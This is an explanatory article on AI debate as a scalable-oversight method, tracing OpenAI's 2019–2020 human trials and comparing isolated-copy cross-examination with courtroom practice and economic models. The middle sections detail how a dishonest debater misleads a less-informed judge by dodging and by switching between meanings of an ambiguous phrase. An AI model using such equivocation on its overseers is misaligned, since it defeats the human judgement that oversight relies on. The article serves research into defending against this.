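# Cross-Examination Protocols for AI Oversight and Their Legal Background

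## AI debate before a human judge, and the problem of ambiguity

Cross-examination protocols are rules for debates between AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. An opponent or the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot hear one another, and the judge sees any contradictions between their answers. A team at the AI company OpenAI developed a protocol of this kind in late 2019, after watching people debate physics puzzles under simpler rules and finding that whoever defended the wrong answer could often avoid defeat by being vague.

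The protocols belong to a field called scalable oversight, which develops methods that let people correctly supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. The term covers two difficulties: human attention is scarce, and AI systems may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which concerned the first difficulty, and cites a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which concerned the second. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. Debate mostly addresses the second difficulty, where a judge reads every word and still cannot tell who is right. It remains a research proposal, and Bodkin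 and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Why the judge needs help

Much of AI training relies on people to score a system's outputs, and makes highly rated kinds of output more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), compare this kind of training to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist would have little reason to be careful, or even right. They also mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip the evaluators watched.

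*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. In harder cases still, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, so the person needs someone to criticise the criticism, and so on, which leads to a debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over the judge may lie more in facts about the world that people have not learned than in reasoning power.

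### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states any answer it likes, even the same one as the other. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other mislead the judge. The agents play this game during training. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts can replace the person in most training debates. After training, the developer can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

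The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, an agent trained only to win should end up telling the truth and exposing its opponent's mistakes, because lying would lose the debate. They offer an analogy from complexity theory in support, but say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

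"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice goes first and answers "Alaska". Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would side with him. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

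The full case for Bali or Alaska is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path down it. The judge can rely on that path only because a capable opponent had every chance to steer toward the weakest point. For the same reason, an agent that changes its argument midway has to lose. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice answers "no, Hawaii", Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

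The only experiment in the 2018 paper measured how much a liar gains when it doesn't have to commit to one answer. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing real pixels to the classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its false digit during the debate and won if the classifier chose any wrong digit. The gap was wider with four pixels, where the honest side won 85.2% of the time if the liar had to commit in advance and 59.7% if it didn't. Because the evidence was pixels rather than sentences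 and the judge was a classifier, the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

### The human trials at OpenAI

Irving and colleagues had asked for tests with people, and a team at OpenAI began them in the second half of 2019. Human experts stood in for advanced AI systems. The honest debater defended the correct answer and never lied, the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one, and a judge without their expertise tried to tell which debater was honest.

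The team tried several kinds of task before settling on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that require careful conceptual understanding but hardly any calculation. They wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters could answer reliably, and that no single neat argument would settle. Such puzzles were hard to find. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could easily explain why. When someone tried to construct the dishonest case for other questions, the wording proved loose enough to make the "wrong" answer fairly reasonable.

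The team originally planned an ordinary experiment in which debaters would write free text in turns of up to 350 characters and crowd workers on Mechanical Turk would read the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before seeing anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. But the workers rushed, so the team found better judges and let them talk with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

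Barnes and colleagues then dropped the baselines and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In the theory, honesty has a fundamental advantage, which a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown. The simpler target was also much quicker to check, so the team could change the rules more often.

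From then on they mostly debated among themselves, looked for a failure, changed the rules and tried again. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes rightly remarked that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this. Barnes and colleagues describe and illustrate types of failure, but they do not count how often each occurred or claim that any set of rules reached the 90% target. In one debate they discuss, Barnes played both sides. Trials like these can show that a trick exists and that intelligent people fall for it, but not how often it occurs. Any comparison between two sets of rules also relies on the impressions of the people who wrote both.

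Finding good judges also remained difficult. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that paid workers from another platform, Positly, also gave poor judgements, partly through inattention. The researchers introduced a screening test that judges passed by getting all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition ensured that the real puzzles would still be hard for those who passed.

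### Dodging, and the attempt to stop it

Debate works only if the honest debater can bring the argument to the flawed step and keep it there. In free-text debates, the honest debater often could not do this. In one iceberg debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater claimed not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. In many debates, both debaters ended up restating the most attractive part of their case.

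In a subtler version of the same trick, a dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong answer within that framework. If this debater set the terms, the honest one spent the debate attacking that framework and never got to present their own.

Barnes told Filan that she thought the difficulty was more than judges not reading closely enough. If two physicists discuss a problem that the judge does not understand at all, and each says that the other has made a mistake, the judge cannot tell from the text which accusation to pursue, however closely they read it. The debaters do know, at least in the cases the team had in mind, so the rules should make use of their knowledge.

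Barnes and colleagues addressed the problem by narrowing the debate, round by round, to one disputed claim. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The defender either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the defender's own argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next round. When the rounds run out or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides who won the final round, and that debater wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing which objection to pursue, so as a precaution they let the dishonest debater choose.

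They illustrate the procedure with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects to the count for the numbers up to 10, which the dishonest debater gives as five when it is four. After one more round, the debaters disagree about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which a judge can check without counting all the primes up to 20.

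The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous because it may or may not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 has already been counted among the primes up to 5. If it doesn't, the two ranges don't overlap, but the claim of two primes is false because the range contains only 7. The dishonest debater would like to include 5 when the opponent challenges the count and exclude it when the opponent challenges the addition.

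### The ambiguity problem

Narrowing stopped a good deal of the dodging and brought this other weakness into the open. To break a small claim off a large argument is to throw away the surrounding text, and the surrounding text was what fixed the meaning of the words. Barnes and colleagues give the general form. The dishonest debater argues:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X implies Y (step 2), where X is a phrase with at least two reasonable senses. In sense X1, it is true but does not imply Y, and in sense X2, it implies Y but is false. The argument fails in either sense, yet each step looks sound alone. If the honest debater challenges step 1, the dishonest debater says they meant X1, and if the challenge is to step 2, they say they meant X2. The rules force the honest debater to pick one step, so the dishonest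 debater can always choose a sense after hearing the challenge. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, under attack, says they only meant a modest one.

The judge cannot rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because an honest debater who has 250 characters to introduce an unfamiliar concept will be ambiguous too.

The case that brought this home to the team was a floating iceberg. The puzzle in *Thinking Physics*, as a reader posting under the name neorich recounts it on a physics forum, has three baths full to the brim, and the iceberg in the first has an air bubble inside it. When it melts, the bath stays exactly full. The reason is that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. A lecture slide from the university course *Physics 101* gives the argument for plain ice, and in symbols, with ρ for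 the density of water and g for gravity, it runs:

ρ · V(displaced) · g = weight of the ice = ρ · V(meltwater) · g

The two volumes are therefore equal, and the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the waterline. An air bubble adds almost no weight, so it makes no noticeable difference.

The dishonest argument from the OpenAI debates is that once the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

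A made-up example shows where the switch happens. Suppose the iceberg consists of 1,000 cubic centimetres of ice weighing 900 grams, around a 200-cubic-centimetre air bubble that is entirely below the waterline and whose weight can be ignored. The iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water, 700 by the ice and 200 by the bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until it displaces 900 cubic centimetres by itself. The displacement of *the ice* has increased from 700 to 900, so X1 is true, but no water spills because the ice has only taken over the room that the air used to occupy. The displacement of *the whole iceberg*, counting the ice and any trapped air, stays at 900. X2 is the false claim that this total increases, which would make the bath overflow.

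Challenge the overflow, and the debater was talking about the whole iceberg. Challenge the increase, and they were talking about the ice.

Barnes and colleagues list further senses of "the displacement due to the iceberg". It can refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, and these differ when there is also air below the waterline. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force that the iceberg actually exerts downward, which is slightly less because air buoys it up. The displacement might also include displaced air. Any of these choices can turn a true sentence into a false one. People can also confuse these senses in good faith. The forum reader neorich had followed the book's explanation, which leaves out the weight of the air, and still concluded that the level must fall, because trapped air weighs something and that weight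 leaves the bath when the ice melts.

### Why asking for clarification is not enough

The honest debater could respond by asking which sense the other debater means. Barnes and colleagues agree that this works if X1 and X2 are the only candidates. It stops working when the concept needs more explanation than the judge has time to read. Each clarification then uses words that themselves need clarifying, and at the end of the ten minutes at least two senses are still possible, which is enough for the dishonest debater to exploit the ambiguity.

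A debater who has to explain a phrase in the middle of a debate already knows which of their claims is vulnerable, and can choose an explanation that protects it.

Alternatively, the honest debater can skip the question and describe the switch to the judge. In Barnes and colleagues' example from the iceberg debate, the debater explains that the other side earlier used this claim to show that the water spills over, which requires the total displacement to rise, but now defends only a rise in the displacement due to the ice. This explanation takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for a round of objections, and the judge must keep two rounds in mind despite instructions to concentrate on the last one. Barnes told Filan that a judge who looks at a single round will easily read "the iceberg" in whatever way suits that round and never notice the conflict. In the trials, such explanations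 might succeed occasionally but did not do so reliably. Displacement is an easy concept, and Barnes and colleagues expected worse results on subjects less familiar to the judge.

Barnes first considered commitment, much as in the digit experiment, where the debaters would begin by writing down every claim they might want to use. She gave it up because there are far too many possible lines of attack to prepare for in writing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a lighter form of it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, requiring their AI debaters to stick to a fixed general position so that they could not exploit linguistic ambiguity. Their worry was a little different from hers. They thought that models trained to be truthful would drift into defending the same view in different words. Their rule also depends on the experimenters knowing the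 two general positions in advance, which they can't in an argument like the one about icebergs and bubbles, where the ambiguous phrase appears three rounds in.

The OpenAI team's next rules leave the phrase unchanged. The clarifying question goes to an isolated copy of the debater, restored to the point just after it wrote the phrase, when it had no information about which step would be attacked.

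## Cross-examination in court and the rules that support it

Courts have long questioned witnesses out of each other's hearing to stop them from fitting their stories together. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, this practice supports cross-examination. A witness first answers questions from the side that called them, which is called direct examination. The opposing side then cross-examines the witness, and the first side can ask further questions, called redirect examination, to repair any damage to the testimony. A judge or jury that did not see the events decides whom to believe.

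### What the questions test

A witness can mislead a court by seeing or remembering an event badly, lying about it, or using words that listeners understand differently. Justia's *Confrontation*, a guide to an accused person's right to face opposing witnesses, lists perception, memory, sincerity and apparent meaning as points on which an opponent might question a statement. Suppose a witness says that the defendant drove away in a black car. The opposing lawyer can ask how dark the street was, how many weeks passed before the witness told the police, whether the witness owes the other side money, and whether "black" might include dark blue.

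Direct examination also leaves things out, because the lawyer conducting it asks about whatever helps their own side. A witness who truthfully describes a stabbing may not mention that the victim reached for a weapon first. The other side's questions can bring out such facts.

In *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, the philosophers De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that the main goal of cross-examination is to weaken the source of a claim, and disproving the claim is secondary. If the street was too dark to recognise anyone, that undermines a report that the defendant was there as much as a report that he wasn't. They describe a Colombian case in which a man testified that he had seen a group attack a student who was later found dead. The defence produced records showing that the witness had been on duty that night as a security guard at a building far away.

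Cross-examination can help a listener who knows little about the subject, since anyone can see that a person cannot be in two places at once. But a lawyer can also use it to undermine good evidence by discrediting whoever brought it. In O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, the detective Mark Fuhrman had found a bloody glove on Simpson's estate. Under cross-examination he denied having used a particular racial slur, and tapes then showed that he had used it repeatedly. The tapes had no bearing on whose blood was on the glove, but in De Benedetto and Peruzzi's reading, the jurors' reasons to distrust Fuhrman outweighed what the glove seemed to prove.

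### The rules that give the questions force

Witnesses in court must answer questions unless they have a recognised privilege, such as the right not to incriminate themselves. Those who refuse without one risk a fine or jail for contempt of court. A judge who could impose these penalties would have made it harder for the dishonest debaters in the OpenAI trials to dodge questions.

The lawyer may also ask leading questions, which suggest an answer, such as "You had been drinking, hadn't you?" Rule 611 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence discourages them on direct examination, where a friendly witness could agree to the lawyer's version of events. Courts ordinarily allow them on cross-examination, because a hostile witness has no wish to agree and a narrow question leaves less room to stray from the subject. The same rule limits cross-examination to the subjects of the direct examination and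 the witness's credibility, unless the judge allows more. North Carolina's version of the rule lets the lawyer ask about anything relevant to the case. Under both versions, the judge controls the questioning and should protect witnesses from harassment.

If the witness has given a different account before, the lawyer can confront them with it. Rule 613 covers these prior inconsistent statements. The lawyer typically has the witness repeat their current account, establishes when, where and to whom they gave the earlier one, and then reads the earlier one out. The lawyer doesn't have to show it to the witness first, but the opposing lawyer can ask to see it.

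A witness who denies the earlier statement may face outside proof of it, such as a recording or the testimony of the person who heard it. Since December 2024, the witness must normally have a chance to explain or deny the statement before the lawyer introduces that proof. *FRE 613 Prior Statements*, from the study guide Crushendo, explains that this chance could previously come at any time, and that the court could dispense with it in the interests of justice. The new order is fairer to the witness and often quicker, because the lawyer doesn't need outside proof if the witness admits the inconsistency. If the two statements only seem to conflict, the witness can often explain why, though a lying witness can also use the chance to invent an innocent explanation.

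Finally, a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury, for which US federal law allows up to five years in prison. The law does not cover answers that are literally true but evasive, a gap similar to the one in the iceberg debates. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, and that the questioner is responsible for following up an evasive answer with a more precise question.

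### Susanna and the separation of witnesses

The classic story about separating witnesses is that of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include as chapter 13 of the Book of Daniel and Protestants usually place in the Apocrypha. Two elders who serve as judges hide in a garden in Babylon and tell Susanna that unless she sleeps with them, they will say they caught her there with a young man. She refuses, so they testify against her, and the assembly believes them because of their position and condemns her to death.

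Daniel, still a youth, protests that nobody has examined the accusers. He separates them and asks each which tree he saw the couple under. The first says a mastic tree and the second an evergreen oak. The assembly frees Susanna and puts the elders to death, the penalty they had sought for her.

The elders had agreed on a story, but two people cannot agree in advance on every detail of an event that never happened. Daniel asked about a detail that both would have seen if they had been telling the truth. The second elder had not heard the first say "mastic", so he had to invent a tree instead of repeating the answer. The assembly could see the contradiction without knowing anything about the garden.

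Such a contradiction is weaker evidence of lying if honest witnesses would often contradict each other too. Suppose the garden has five kinds of tree and two liars each name one at random. They will disagree 80% of the time. If two honest witnesses would disagree 10% of the time, liars are eight times as likely to contradict each other. If honest witnesses pay little attention to trees and would disagree 40% of the time, liars are only twice as likely to do so. A contradiction also doesn't show which witness is wrong. That hardly mattered for Susanna, because the case against her depended on both.

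In American federal courts, Rule 615 requires the judge to send witnesses out of the courtroom if either side asks, so that they cannot hear one another testify. The rule exempts the parties, one representative of an organisation that is a party, anyone whose presence is essential to presenting a side's case, and anyone a statute allows to attend. The parties can therefore hear all the other witnesses, even though they have the strongest reason to adjust their stories.

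An ordinary exclusion order only removes witnesses from the courtroom, as Crushendo notes in *FRE 615 Excluding Witnesses*, so they could still read a transcript outside. To prevent this, a 2023 amendment lets judges issue further orders that keep excluded witnesses away from the testimony. But no order at trial can undo what witnesses agreed among themselves months earlier, so the questioner has to find something they forgot to discuss, as Daniel did.

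### The case for questioning by an opponent

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Lawyers constantly quote this phrase, but usually leave out his concession shortly afterwards that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood." The economists Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote the concession in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and add that Wigmore thought people seldom reflected on why the method worked.

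The US Supreme Court gave a fuller argument in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford had stabbed Kenneth Lee, who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. Crawford said he had acted in self-defence. Sylvia did not testify at his trial, but the prosecution played a tape of her statement to the police, which cast doubt on his account. Precedent at the time allowed courts to admit the tape if a judge found the statement reliable, and Washington's highest court decided that it was.

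The Supreme Court reversed. The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Court interpreted this as a right to have evidence tested in a particular way, by cross-examination. Admitting testimony without cross-examination because it is obviously reliable would be like skipping the jury because the defendant is obviously guilty. When a witness cannot attend, the prosecution may use a statement of this kind only if the defendant had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine the witness.

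Much of the opinion describes how badly the reliability test had worked. One court had found a statement more reliable because it was detailed, and another because the incriminating part was fleeting. Colorado's highest court had treated one statement as more reliable because the witness spoke immediately after the events, and another because two years had passed. In 1999 several U.S. Supreme Court justices had thought it "highly unlikely" that an accomplice's confession incriminating the accused could pass the test. A later study found that appellate courts had since admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases.

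Sylvia Crawford's statement also shows what cross-examination might have uncovered. The trial judge relied on her having been an eyewitness, though she had told the police that she shut her eyes during part of the fight. The decisive issue was whether Lee reached for a weapon before or after her husband stabbed him. A detective had asked her whether Lee did anything "to fight back from this assault". This leading question did much to make her statement ambiguous, because it assumed that the assault had already begun, so her answer could not settle the order of events. The state's highest court thought the statement reliable partly because it was as ambiguous on this point as her husband's. The Supreme Court concluded instead that such an ambiguity needs cross-examination.

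*Crawford* binds American criminal courts, and its survey of earlier rulings is good evidence that judges assess untested statements inconsistently. It does not compare jury verdicts reached with and without cross-examination, so it cannot establish that cross-examination helps juries find the truth more often.

### Expert witnesses

Jurors can picture a street fight, but they are less able to judge a disagreement between a toxicologist and an epidemiologist about a drug. Such disagreements are the closest courtroom equivalent to AI oversight in which a judge must decide between two speakers who both know far more than the judge does.

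In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. Lower courts had rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced this requirement with a broader inquiry, in which the trial judge asks, among other things, whether the expert's theory can be or has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review, how often the method gives wrong results, and how widely scientists accept it. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, calls the judge a "gatekeeper" who lets in expert testimony only if it is relevant and reliable.

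The drug company had warned that a looser standard would let pseudoscience mislead juries. The Court thought this too pessimistic about jurors and the adversarial system. It said the proper way to challenge weak but admissible scientific testimony was vigorous cross-examination, along with contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury.

In *Daubert*, the Court relied on cross-examination to test expert testimony only after a judge had found the testimony reliable. In *Crawford*, it later refused to accept a judge's finding of reliability as a substitute for cross-examination. The two decisions are compatible because *Daubert* requires the finding in addition to cross-examination. But judges, like jurors, are usually not scientists, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected at the time that *Daubert* would turn judges into amateur ones. In practice, many judges left hard questions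 about an expert's methods for cross-examination in front of the jury. A 2023 amendment to the rule on experts aims to stop this. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* describes it as a correction of more than two decades of missteps by many federal courts.

### Letting the judge ask the questions

John Langbein, an American legal historian, dismissed Wigmore's praise of cross-examination in 1985 as "nothing more than an article of faith." He thought German civil courts did better. There, the judge leads the investigation and is the "examiner-in-chief", as Langbein put it in a phrase quoted in Timmerbeil's article on expert witnesses. Witnesses tell their stories in their own words, and the judge asks questions to test and fill out their accounts. The lawyers can then add questions, but they usually ask few. When the case needs an expert, the court ordinarily chooses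 one.

Langbein objected mainly to partisanship. American lawyers prepare their own witnesses before trial, and sometimes coach them, and he considered cross-examination a feeble remedy. But cross-examination can also discredit honest testimony. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, warned that a skilful cross-examiner can "make a truthful witness look like a liar." A judge who wants only the right answer has no reason to do that.

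A judge who questions witnesses needs to know what to ask. An opponent who has studied the case for months, and who loses if a false claim stands, is more likely than the judge to find the claim's weak point. German procedure partly allows for this by letting the lawyers propose witnesses and lines of inquiry, and *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998) reports that Langbein's account gives them this role. The lawyers are therefore still adversaries, and the disagreement is largely about who asks the questions. This matters because a German lawyer who questions a witness at length after the judge has finished may seem to imply that the judge doesn't know their job. A lawyer may hold back to avoid giving that impression, so anything the judge missed can stay out of the record.

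The legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a related objection decades earlier. He argued that anyone who directs an inquiry soon forms a theory of the case and then tends to notice whatever fits it, while hearing both sides argue keeps the question open for longer. This objection applies particularly to a judge with a mistaken habit of mind, because the same habit would shape the judge's questions. Fuller's claim is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology, and German judges also have to give written reasons that a higher court can examine.

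Ronald Allen's 1988 reply to Langbein had a title complaining of "idealization and caricature" in comparisons of legal systems. In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, Cavallini and Cirillo (2022) think neither system is superior, because each suits the history, laws and institutions of the countries that use it. They also see the two converging, with judges in common-law countries now managing cases more actively.

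Fluet and Lanzi mention a mixed arrangement proposed in the American dispute over whether students accused of sexual assault should be able to cross-examine their accusers at university hearings. The accused student would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the most useful ones. The student, who has a motive to find weak points, would still look for them but would lose the chance to bully the witness.

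### When a partisan questioner informs the judge

Economic models allow a cleaner comparison because the modeller can hold everything else fixed. In a 1998 model by Hyun Song Shin, an arbitrator decides better after hearing two partisan sides than after investigating alone, even if the arbitrator's own information is on average as good as theirs. Fluet and Lanzi build on this model by adding cross-examination and get a less encouraging result.

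In their model, a plaintiff has to prove a claim to an arbitrator. Both sides can spend money looking for evidence but may not find it. In their numerical example, half of all cases contain a single piece of evidence, which points to the right side 70% of the time. The other half also contain a second piece, which is conclusive. Nobody can forge evidence, but a plaintiff who finds an unfavourable second piece can withhold it and submit only the first. If the defendant hasn't found it either, the arbitrator cannot tell this plaintiff from one who has disclosed everything.

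Cross-examination is a test for hidden evidence, and it makes mistakes. An honest plaintiff fails it with probability α and a plaintiff who is hiding something fails it with probability β. The defendant's lawyer can make the test harsher, which raises both numbers. The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, but a test that everyone failed would tell the arbitrator nothing. So the lawyer makes it harsher until a failure is only just enough to turn the arbitrator against the plaintiff. In Fluet and Lanzi's notation, that point is where

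α · k_P · (1 − θ) = β · k_D · θ · (1 − e_D)

Here θ is the probability that a second piece exists, and e_D is the probability that the defendant finds the evidence. k_D is the probability that the first piece favours the plaintiff when the defendant is in the right, and k_P is how much more probable it is that the piece favours the plaintiff and the plaintiff is in the right. The left side is the arbitrator's loss from ruling against honest plaintiffs who fail, and the right side is the arbitrator's gain from catching the others. The lawyer stops where the loss equals the gain.

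In the example, out of 1,000 cases in which the plaintiff has submitted only the first piece and the defendant has produced nothing, about 828 plaintiffs are honest and 172 are hiding something. Of the honest plaintiffs, 70%, or 580, deserve to win, and none of those hiding something do. An arbitrator who asks no questions and always rules for the plaintiff is therefore right in 580 cases.

About 364 honest plaintiffs and 146 dishonest ones fail under cross-examination. Of these 510, 255 deserve to win and 255 deserve to lose. The arbitrator now rules against all of them and is right in half of these cases, as before. The total is still 580, but some wrongful wins have been replaced by wrongful losses.

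Cross-examination then does harm by making both sides search less for evidence before the hearing. The plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence that questioning may discredit, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of looking for counter-evidence. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence drops from 86% to 79% and the defendant's from 50% to 31%, so the arbitrator decides with less information.

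Redirect examination changes the result. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask a follow-up question that separates strong signs of concealment from weak ones, and the arbitrator will then excuse the weak ones. Because the defendant's lawyer expects this, they choose a milder test from the start. Fluet and Lanzi ran the example with two kinds of test, the second of which more readily makes any plaintiff look guilty:

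| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| First test, cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First test, with redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second test, cross-examination only | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second test, with redirect | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

An arbitrator who saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. The best procedure in the table is less than one percentage point more accurate than asking no questions, and with the second test, redirect doesn't fully make up for the accuracy lost through cross-examination. These percentages depend on the numbers Fluet and Lanzi chose and are not estimates of real trials. The finding that cross-examination alone lowers accuracy holds more generally in their model, provided that questioning is informative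 enough to change the arbitrator's mind.

They also show that cross-examination with redirect gives the arbitrator the same information as a neutral arbitrator's own questions would. This supports Langbein only if the arbitrator can ask everything the lawyers can, and a judge who knows less than the parties may be unable to do that.

The arbitrator in the model is also more careful than most people. They know that the questioner is partisan and discount each failed answer by exactly the right amount. An arbitrator who treated every failed answer as a sign of dishonesty would wrongly rule against more honest plaintiffs. In the model, people can deceive only by staying silent. Everyone agrees on what each piece of evidence means, so nobody could win by switching between two senses of "displacement".

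## How an AI debater is cross-examined through isolated copies

A developer makes an isolated copy by saving an AI system partway through a debate and restarting it later from that point. Nobody can do this with human witnesses, because they cannot forget what they heard after that point. Barnes told Filan (2021) that she was more pleased with cross-examination than with any of the OpenAI team's other rules.

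### The 2020 rules

Barnes and colleagues add cross-examination to their narrowing procedure, in which each round of the debate concerns one disputed claim. It works as follows:

1. A debater picks something its opponent has written, which may be a claim, an objection or an answer from an earlier cross-examination.
2. The debater writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
3. The question goes to a copy of the opponent, restored to the point just after it wrote the chosen text.
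4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The debater can put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times in all.
6. The debater chooses an answer to show the judge, who sees it next to the question.

When this exchange appears in the transcript, it takes the place of an argument the questioner could have made for its own case. But the answers can be useful even if the judge never sees them, because the questioner can read them before deciding which claim to attack.

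If an answer is vague, the questioner can ask for clarification. That question goes to a copy of the debater that has just written the vague answer and has no information about the later rounds.

Barnes told Filan that, under the rules, an ambiguous statement means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. In a reply to a reader, the team applied the same definition to questions that debaters write during a debate. The team was less sure about the question that starts the debate. A person who asks "What should I do?" may not know everything relevant to the answer, and it was unclear whether the question's meaning could include what they did not know.

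### The primes example

In the debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater would include 5 in the range "between 5 and 10" when defending its count of two primes, but exclude it when defending its addition. Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy has to answer without being told whether the objection will be to the count or the addition.

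In Barnes and colleagues' version, the copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater objects to the count and says the range contains one prime. The dishonest debater could defend its count of two only by including 5, and the honest debater could then show the judge the copy's answer, which excluded 5. No further objection is possible, so the judge decides the debate on this claim.

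If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected to the addition.

### How this differs from plain debate

In plain debate, a debater explains its words after learning which of its claims is under attack. Using isolated copies in effect makes it commit to a meaning beforehand. It needs to spell out only the claims its opponent asks about, unlike in Barnes's abandoned plan for written commitments.

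Barnes and colleagues mention two further benefits of early commitment. The debaters can establish which claims they both accept, and the judge can then treat those as true. A debater can also make its opponent take a position on a question the opponent would rather avoid.

The questioning also takes place outside the judge's reading time, and the judge sees only what a debater chooses to quote from it. Ten full exchanges of up to 400 characters each would be far too much for a judge who has ten minutes for the whole debate.

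Cross-examination also gives the honest debater quotations from its opponent, which are better evidence than an accusation. In plain debate, the honest debater can say that its opponent has switched between two meanings of "displacement", but the opponent can deny it, and a judge who doesn't understand displacement has to decide whom to believe. After cross-examination, the judge can compare two statements by the same debater.

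### The dilemma for a dishonest debater

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination leaves a dishonest debater with no good way to answer. Their argument rests on these premises:

1. An isolated copy does not know which step of its argument the opponent will attack.
2. When the opponent asks what an ambiguous phrase means, the copies either mostly agree or contradict one another.
3. If they mostly agree, the honest debater can find the step that fails under that meaning and make it the subject of the debate.
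4. If they contradict one another, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.
5. The judge will recognise the false step or the contradiction and rule against the dishonest debater.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline or only the ice. If most copies say only the ice, the honest debater would attack the step from increased displacement to overflow. If most copies include the air, it would attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. A debater that answers at random also gains little. Barnes pointed out to Filan that repeating the question would expose the randomness. If each copy chose between two meanings by coin toss, ten answers would include both meanings 99.8% of the time.

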